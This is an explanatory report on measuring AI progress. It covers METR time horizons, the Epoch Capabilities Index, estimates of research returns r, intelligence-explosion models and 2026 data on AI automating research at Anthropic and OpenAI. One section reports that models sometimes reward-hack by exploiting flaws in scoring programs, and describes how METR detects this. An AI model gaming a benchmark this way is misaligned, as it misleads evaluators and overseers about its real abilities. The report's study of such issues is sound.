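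### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress over the same years looks different on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. The best score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year while training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, so returns to compute diminish on this scale.

The two measures are roughly consistent. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and the index gains 14.5 points a year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 points. Equal gains on the index correspond to equal multiples of the horizon, much as equal gains in Elo rating correspond to equal multiples of a chess program's odds of winning.

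One year of progress can therefore fit three descriptions of the returns to training compute. The index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and the horizon rises as compute to the power 1.2. The exponential of the index, which Cunningham and colleagues used, rises as compute to the power 6.5, though that exponent comes from the effect of compute alone.

If better algorithms act like extra compute, the split between compute and software should not depend on how ability is measured. Any measure then depends only on effective compute, and the software share is the share of effective compute's growth that comes from algorithms. Tadepalli checked his estimate of 46% against an earlier index that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, and got 52%.

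The Epoch index gives a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points. At that rate, compute growth of 4.5 times a year would explain about 10 of the 14 or 15 points, leaving about a third for software. These estimates are close enough to suggest that compute and software both matter, but too uncertain to establish which contributes more.

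### Objections to horizons

#### The 50% bar

An agent that fails half the time is little use where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207, so requiring greater reliability shortened the horizons but barely changed their growth rate.

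Nobody can measure time horizons at 99% reliability. A METR author estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far fewer than 1% of which could contain errors. Under Ord's constant-rate model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6. Ord reports that Hamilton's curves and METR's give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

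#### Mostly software tasks

METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR's tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most work depends on knowledge of the project and the people involved. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

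#### Few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is even more fragile.

- Without the tasks that METR has made public, its horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because it did so well on a handful of public tasks in AI research.
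- If METR counts every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon falls to nine hours, even though that is a better performance. Occasional slips on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point further out.
- Adjusting for errors in the task lengths would lower it by roughly 25% to 40%. METR found that about 80% of the times recorded by individual contractors were within a factor of three of a task's true length.

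The long-run trend is more reliable than any one estimate because horizons have grown so much. They rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of about 140 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were six hours, the doubling time would be about 160 days. Growth would still be fast, but the exponent on training compute would fall from about 1.1 to 1.0, so the data cannot establish whether returns on this measure are increasing.

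The trend's shape is also disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss refitted the data while allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the estimated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

#### Cheating and training on the test

Models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. It also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to exploit. Any cheating that reviewers missed would lengthen the measured time horizon.

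Developers could also raise a model's measured horizon, even unintentionally, by training on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours in 2025 and that their topics were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks on AI research.

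### What a longer horizon is worth

In the 2026 discussion thread, commenter Ben West described the simplest way to value time horizons, though he thought it implausibly simple. If human labour has a constant hourly wage, an AI that can do tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. By that rule, doubling the horizon would not be worthwhile if it more than doubled the cost of compute.

A METR researcher also rejects a simple conversion from time horizon to automation. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many human interventions, but its failures will probably be more complex, and each may take a person longer to fix. To estimate how much an agent speeds up research, METR would need to know how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it, checking its work and doing parts of the job themselves.

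As horizons lengthen, they could also become a worse guide to the value of progress. METR's author thinks there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do any task a person can, however long. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, and the exponent on compute would rise without limit, even though the AI could still do only a finite amount of research. How soon that happens has to be assumed. In one forecasting model, changing the parameter that controls this timing moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

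## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Time horizons grew while AI companies were adding chips and researchers every year, so the trend does not show how much research each improvement took. Once AI systems do the research themselves, that amount determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### From research productivity to r

Economists had already found diminishing returns to research in other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, measured research productivity, the rate at which a technology improves divided by the research effort behind it. According to the summary in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research over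 time. If a technology improves by 10% a year in two different decades, but the second decade takes ten times the effort, its research productivity has fallen by 90%.

A fall like this is compatible with very good returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. Both figures may be too high, but hardware is the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of research there still produced several doublings of performance.

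The quantity r is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It comes from the idea-production equation, which has the same form as Jones's model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, while β and λ again account for ideas getting harder to find and for duplicated work. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

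If that growth rate is steady, E^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β. Writing g_A and g_E for the growth rates of software and effort, λ·g_E = β·g_A, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Economists can estimate r from the history of human research. If software efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2, because efficiency would double twice for each doubling of effort.

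When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent a in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Without duplication, λ is 1 and this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last if r is 1.26 and about 15% more if r is 0.83. For a given r, duplication makes the change in doubling time smaller but does not reverse it. With a λ of 0.5 and an r of 1.26, each doubling takes only 7% less time.

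Forethought illustrates the threshold with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18. Two AIs finish the second doubling in three months, and four AIs finish the third in four and a half months, so progress is slowing and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, ideas still get harder to find, but the second doubling takes a month and a half, r is about 1.7, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within eight months.

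### Chess, image recognition and language models

To estimate r for software, researchers need a record of how compute requirements fell at a fixed level of performance, and a count of the people who reduced them. Tadepalli collects the main results. The chess figure comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), and the other two come from Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The last column applies the formula above, assuming no duplication.

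| Domain | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a reported standard error of 0.15, while the other two are 90% intervals. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill also studied a third area of AI research, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71.

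Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Forethought cites, covers problems further from modern AI. Its central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. Forethought adds a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general. It divides the 28% yearly improvement of the median class of algorithm on large problems by the roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates. Using that number to measure research effort is a guess, and close to half of the classes saw almost no improvement.

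The count of researchers is a weakness in all these estimates. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published in each field. A narrow definition of a field leaves out outsiders whose ideas helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. If the number of outsiders grew faster or slower than the number of insiders, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools and prompting. Forethought thinks including them could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities as well as cheaper old ones could double it again. It therefore guesses that r is currently between about 1 and 4. For a world in which the stock of chips has stopped growing, it lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for progress either fizzling out or accelerating explosively. These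 corrections are judgements, and they are larger than most of the differences between the domains.

Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate how fast progress could become. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values for their three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of duplication, and λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's model. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup takes almost two years. The agreement between Forethought and Chan and colleagues is also not fully independent, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote both analyses.

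### Where scaling laws enter

The small exponents of the scaling laws do not appear in r, because efficiency is measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. As with Chinchilla, a gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of a model, however much compute the next cut in loss would take.

The exponents matter when a developer uses an efficiency gain to build a more capable model instead of running more copies. For this case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If the number instead rises as training efficiency to the power κ, the condition for acceleration is r·κ > 1. If research speed is proportional to 1 divided by the reducible loss, Epoch AI's version of the 2022 scaling law makes κ 0.178, and r would have to exceed 5.6, which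 is above every range in the table. If research speed is proportional to the sixth power of 1 divided by the reducible loss, κ is 1.07 and an r of 0.94 is enough. Nobody has measured which power is right.

Growth in compute also affects the historical data used to estimate r. Some methods help only in large models, so some of the apparent return to research may have been a return to scale. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Forethought adds that each increase in hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, and that these would stop if the hardware stayed fixed. Either effect would make r lower during a software intelligence explosion than it has been so far.

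### Two conditions instead of one

Measuring research effort with a single figure also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research instead consists of many tasks that all have to get done. He calls the share of tasks AI can perform its capability, and its output per unit of compute on each task its efficiency. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers are fixed.

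If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. With unlimited compute, research output can still rise no higher than

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, an AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise output to at most about 370 times what people would produce alone. If σ is 0, so that no task can make up for another, the limit is ten times.

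If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. Research output cannot exceed the number of human researchers plus the number of AI workers the chips can run, and without efficiency gains that number does not grow. Sustained acceleration therefore requires the returns to efficiency and capability to each be above 1.

#### The efficiency return

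Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives a return of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements, and the last column shows the return that each would give alone.

| What the measurement covers | Growth per year (natural log) | Weight | Efficiency return if used alone |
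|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed science-test score, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed language-model performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed image-recognition score | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first measurement gets half the weight because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. That measurement covers a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The fourth measurement lowers the average considerably. Dropping it and sharing its weight between the second and third would raise the return to about 1.24.

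The estimate depends even more on how research input is measured. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading AI companies since late 2022. If he also counted compute for experiments, the growth rate of research input would rise to about 1.15 and the return would fall to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give a return above 4. His simulations include a growth rate of 1.15 but none close to 23%. The data also cover different periods, since three of the efficiency series go back to 2012 and the staff figures start ten years later.

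#### The capability return

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share AI can do from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, and that working hours are spread over task lengths according to a power law. From the completion times of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, because the chips are fixed. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

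The slope of that power law depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour makes the slope much flatter and lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead lowers the return to a similar level. Both changes together would lower it to about 0.5, so the capability condition holds under either pessimistic assumption alone but not under both.

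#### What 49% means

Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range 200,000 times and counted how often the two returns exceeded 1.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The middle 95% of draws ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for σ and the slope include many less favourable values.

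He says the 49% is the share of draws that produced a software intelligence explosion, not the probability of one, and that it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He considers it a firmer result that efficiency is the smaller of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all five other inputs together. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

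The model also has limits that no choice of ranges can fix. In it, AI never automates research completely, and an AI with better judgement than any human counts only as a cheaper worker. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments.

### Chips for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks. Whether a shortage would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

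*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, compute and labour replace each other easily, and an explosion requires the usual condition, that the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. Below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

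In the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, their condition becomes r × (labour's share of research input) > 1. Tadepalli cites a figure of about two-thirds for compute's share of research spending. If labour's share is the remaining third, r would have to exceed 3, and none of the central estimates in the first table is close to that.

Their data produced two opposite answers.

| What counts as the compute input | Elasticity of substitution | Standard error |
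|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| The number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and companies bought far more of it per employee, so compute and staff look like easy substitutes when measured by raw compute. However, the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The model does not allow a negative elasticity of substitution, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for two inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

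The evidence for either answer is thin. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so its very close fit to the data is partly automatic.

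The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Forethought argues for an explosion on the grounds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that if someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. But better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful. If researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests as before.

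Scaling laws are the main reason to think that small tests might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought also expects AI researchers to catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and favour methods such as prompting that need little compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from runs a thousand times smaller is not enough by itself. It lets a company run a thousand experiments with the compute of one, but this one-time gain does not remove the ceiling on progress. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation.

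The history of the scaling laws gives some support to each side. In 2020, OpenAI's team drew advice from small models that was wrong for large ones. DeepMind then corrected it with hundreds of runs, all much smaller than Chinchilla. Methods that work only at large scale are the harder problem, since researchers could discard them after a small test.

### The length of each round

The idea-production equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for the leading models can alone take three months or more.

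Suppose an AI starts at level 1 and each three-month round adds the square of its current level. The level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months, but it remains finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after three months. If instead every round adds only 1 but takes half as long as the last, the level passes every finite number within twice the length of the first round. Growth in rounds therefore reaches infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. The gains per round don't have to increase, as long as their sum grows without limit.

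The same limit applies to estimates of r. With an r of 1.26, no duplication and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 34 months. All the doublings that take less than a month fall in the last seven months. If no round can take less than a month, only seven rounds fit into those seven months, though each could still bring far more than one doubling.

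Developers could shorten the rounds by training models faster or by improving an existing model without retraining it. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency is enough to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Ord doubts that either method would shrink the rounds towards zero. The fast loops, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own tool use, affect a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements while the rest stayed the same.

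He thinks a plausible explosion would start at the exponential pace of human research and accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds of improvement get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, provided that each round still improves the system by about the same proportion. Growth would then level off as the software nears some limit. In this account, r can be above 1 for a time without leading to endless acceleration.

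That makes r harder to interpret as a forecast. Whether growth would ever reach infinity depends on returns at every level of capability, including levels no system has reached, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule it out. Returns above 1 are evidence that it would, but how quickly the generation time is falling, and how far it can fall, also matter. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation time.

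### Estimates near 1 and the middle case

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would almost certainly fizzle or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Several estimates now lie close to that rate. The table assumes that r stays constant and that researchers do not duplicate work, and it gives times as multiples of the first doubling time.

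| r | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 30 doublings (about a billion-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 21 | 460 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's efficiency return) | 8.2 | 17 |
| 1.26 (image recognition) | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The first four rows differ by less than a factor of four over the first thousandfold improvement but by a factor of about 60 over a billionfold improvement, so the middle case is plausible at first but not in the long run. An r of 1.07 would produce a very slow explosion, with progress becoming ten times as fast only after about 51 doublings, a gain of about two quadrillionfold. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

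None of this shows that the true r is near 1. Tadepalli's 1.07 is the ratio of two uncertain growth rates, and nothing in his model makes them similar. Forethought agrees with Yudkowsky that r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but suggests that people might keep progress near the rate that an r of 1 would produce. They would restrict research when progress seemed too fast and ease the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments did during the COVID pandemic. In Tadepalli's model, capping efficiency progress would be enough to prevent an explosion, and at his central estimate the cap would have to lower the efficiency return by only about 6%.

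Yudkowsky also meant a pace that people could comfortably follow, and r does not determine the pace at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers if AI systems as good as human experts needed no more computing power than today's. They say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought, so ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. Its rough guess is that software would double every month or two soon after full automation, compared with about every six months in 2025.

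If software initially doubles in a month, progress is fast even when diminishing returns slow it down. With an r of 0.7, the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought attributes roughly the same yearly gain to the leading AI systems of 2025, when hardware growth was also contributing.

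## AI companies automating their own research in 2026

Forecasters mostly use r, the returns to research effort, to ask what would happen once AI does all of AI research. In 2026 people still chose the research questions and supervised the work, but AI models wrote most of the code at some companies. Those companies began to publish figures on how much of the other work the models did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

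| Anthropic's measure | Earlier result | Later result | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic's records of who wrote each line |
| Speed-up of a piece of training code | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 | a timer and a fixed set of correctness checks |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | a Claude model |
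| Next research step better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | a Claude model |
| Share of research work that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models |

Anthropic considers the code figure conservative, because its records have gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other programs generated. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code. Some of the extra code also did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's API, and the supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic would never have spent four years on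 the problem, the fixes did not speed up its next model by four years.

Anthropic's speed-up task gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the checks. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not measure the speed-up of real training runs. A threefold speed-up removes 67% of the running time and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98%, so the progress over that year looks much larger as a multiple than as time saved.

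Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, winning 64% of these comparisons does not mean that a model has better judgement than a researcher. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

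Claude did much better when people had already defined success. In one project, Anthropic tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

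Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research work more broadly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

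The ratings come from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so they depend on what employees wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also has a cut-off, like the exact-match scores on GPT-3's arithmetic. Moderately better models could move much of the work from AL3 to AL4 at once, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

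OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By March 2028, it aims to build an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

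### The work that stays slow

A large gain on part of the work can give a much smaller gain overall. Suppose a research project takes ten days. Eight go on coding and analysis, and two on choosing what to try and checking the results. If AI makes the eight days' work ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, so the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

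where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how much faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work sped up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI has cut the eight days to 0.8, making that part another ten times faster saves only 0.72 of a day and speeds up the project by a further factor of 1.35. As with Hanson's tractor, improvements to one part help the whole less and less. This cause of diminishing returns is separate from ideas getting harder to find, and developers can escape it by widening the share of work that AI speeds up. Raising that share from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed, even if the AI works no faster.

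Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Employees also have more new ideas than the company can pursue. To speed up review, Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, so people would still have had to catch the rest.

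The formula is only a rough guide to research. It assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a company that can code faster would probably choose projects that need more code. It also leaves out experiments that take as long as before because they have to wait until chips are available.

Bottlenecks also make staff surveys hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and how hard it is for people to estimate productivity gains.

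Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster the company as a whole makes progress. Anthropic estimated that for overall progress to double, AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times more than it did. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times, but guesses that making all the human labour about five times faster would be enough.

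If the rate of progress is proportional to a power of labour speed, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. A real fourfold speedup for every employee would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. Both exponents imply steeply diminishing returns to faster labour.

### How much faster progress became

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster overall but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

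In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR then tried to measure the pace from outside. Over 11 weeks between August and October, its staff examined data on Anthropic's compute, staffing and models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the current pace at roughly twice the earlier one. The Indian Express reports a measured ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

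Points on the index correspond roughly to doublings of the time horizon, so even the old pace meant exponential growth in the length of task models could complete. A faster rise on the index therefore means that horizons are doubling more quickly. This makes the result harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale, although several other choices affect it.

- The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.
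- METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would make the later pace look like a larger acceleration than it was.
- The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at real work.
- Including unreleased models raises the ratio. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to its data on newer models.

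METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by scaling up training compute faster, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

If AI produced 80% of a rise in speed from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR's headline figure therefore conflicts much less than it seems to with Anthropic's finding that AI has not doubled the pace. But the same calculation gives 2.6 at the top of METR's range, so the two could still differ widely. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

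By October, Anthropic employees were estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. But a twelvefold individual gain is compatible with a 1.7-fold overall speedup. By Amdahl's law, that speedup would result from a twelvefold gain on 45% of the work that determines progress and no gain on the rest.

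Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but found it hard to say by how much.

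The technologist Ramez Naam, who had argued in 2014 that building better minds gets disproportionately harder, drew a different conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he read the company's results on real tasks from its own research as flat. Flat results are compatible with a fast-rising index if models are improving mainly on work that a program can check. They could also mean that the remaining tasks are the hardest ones, where many failures become successes only after a long period without visible progress. The difference matters for self-improvement because if models get better only at checkable work, the unchecked work will eventually become the bottleneck.

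### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

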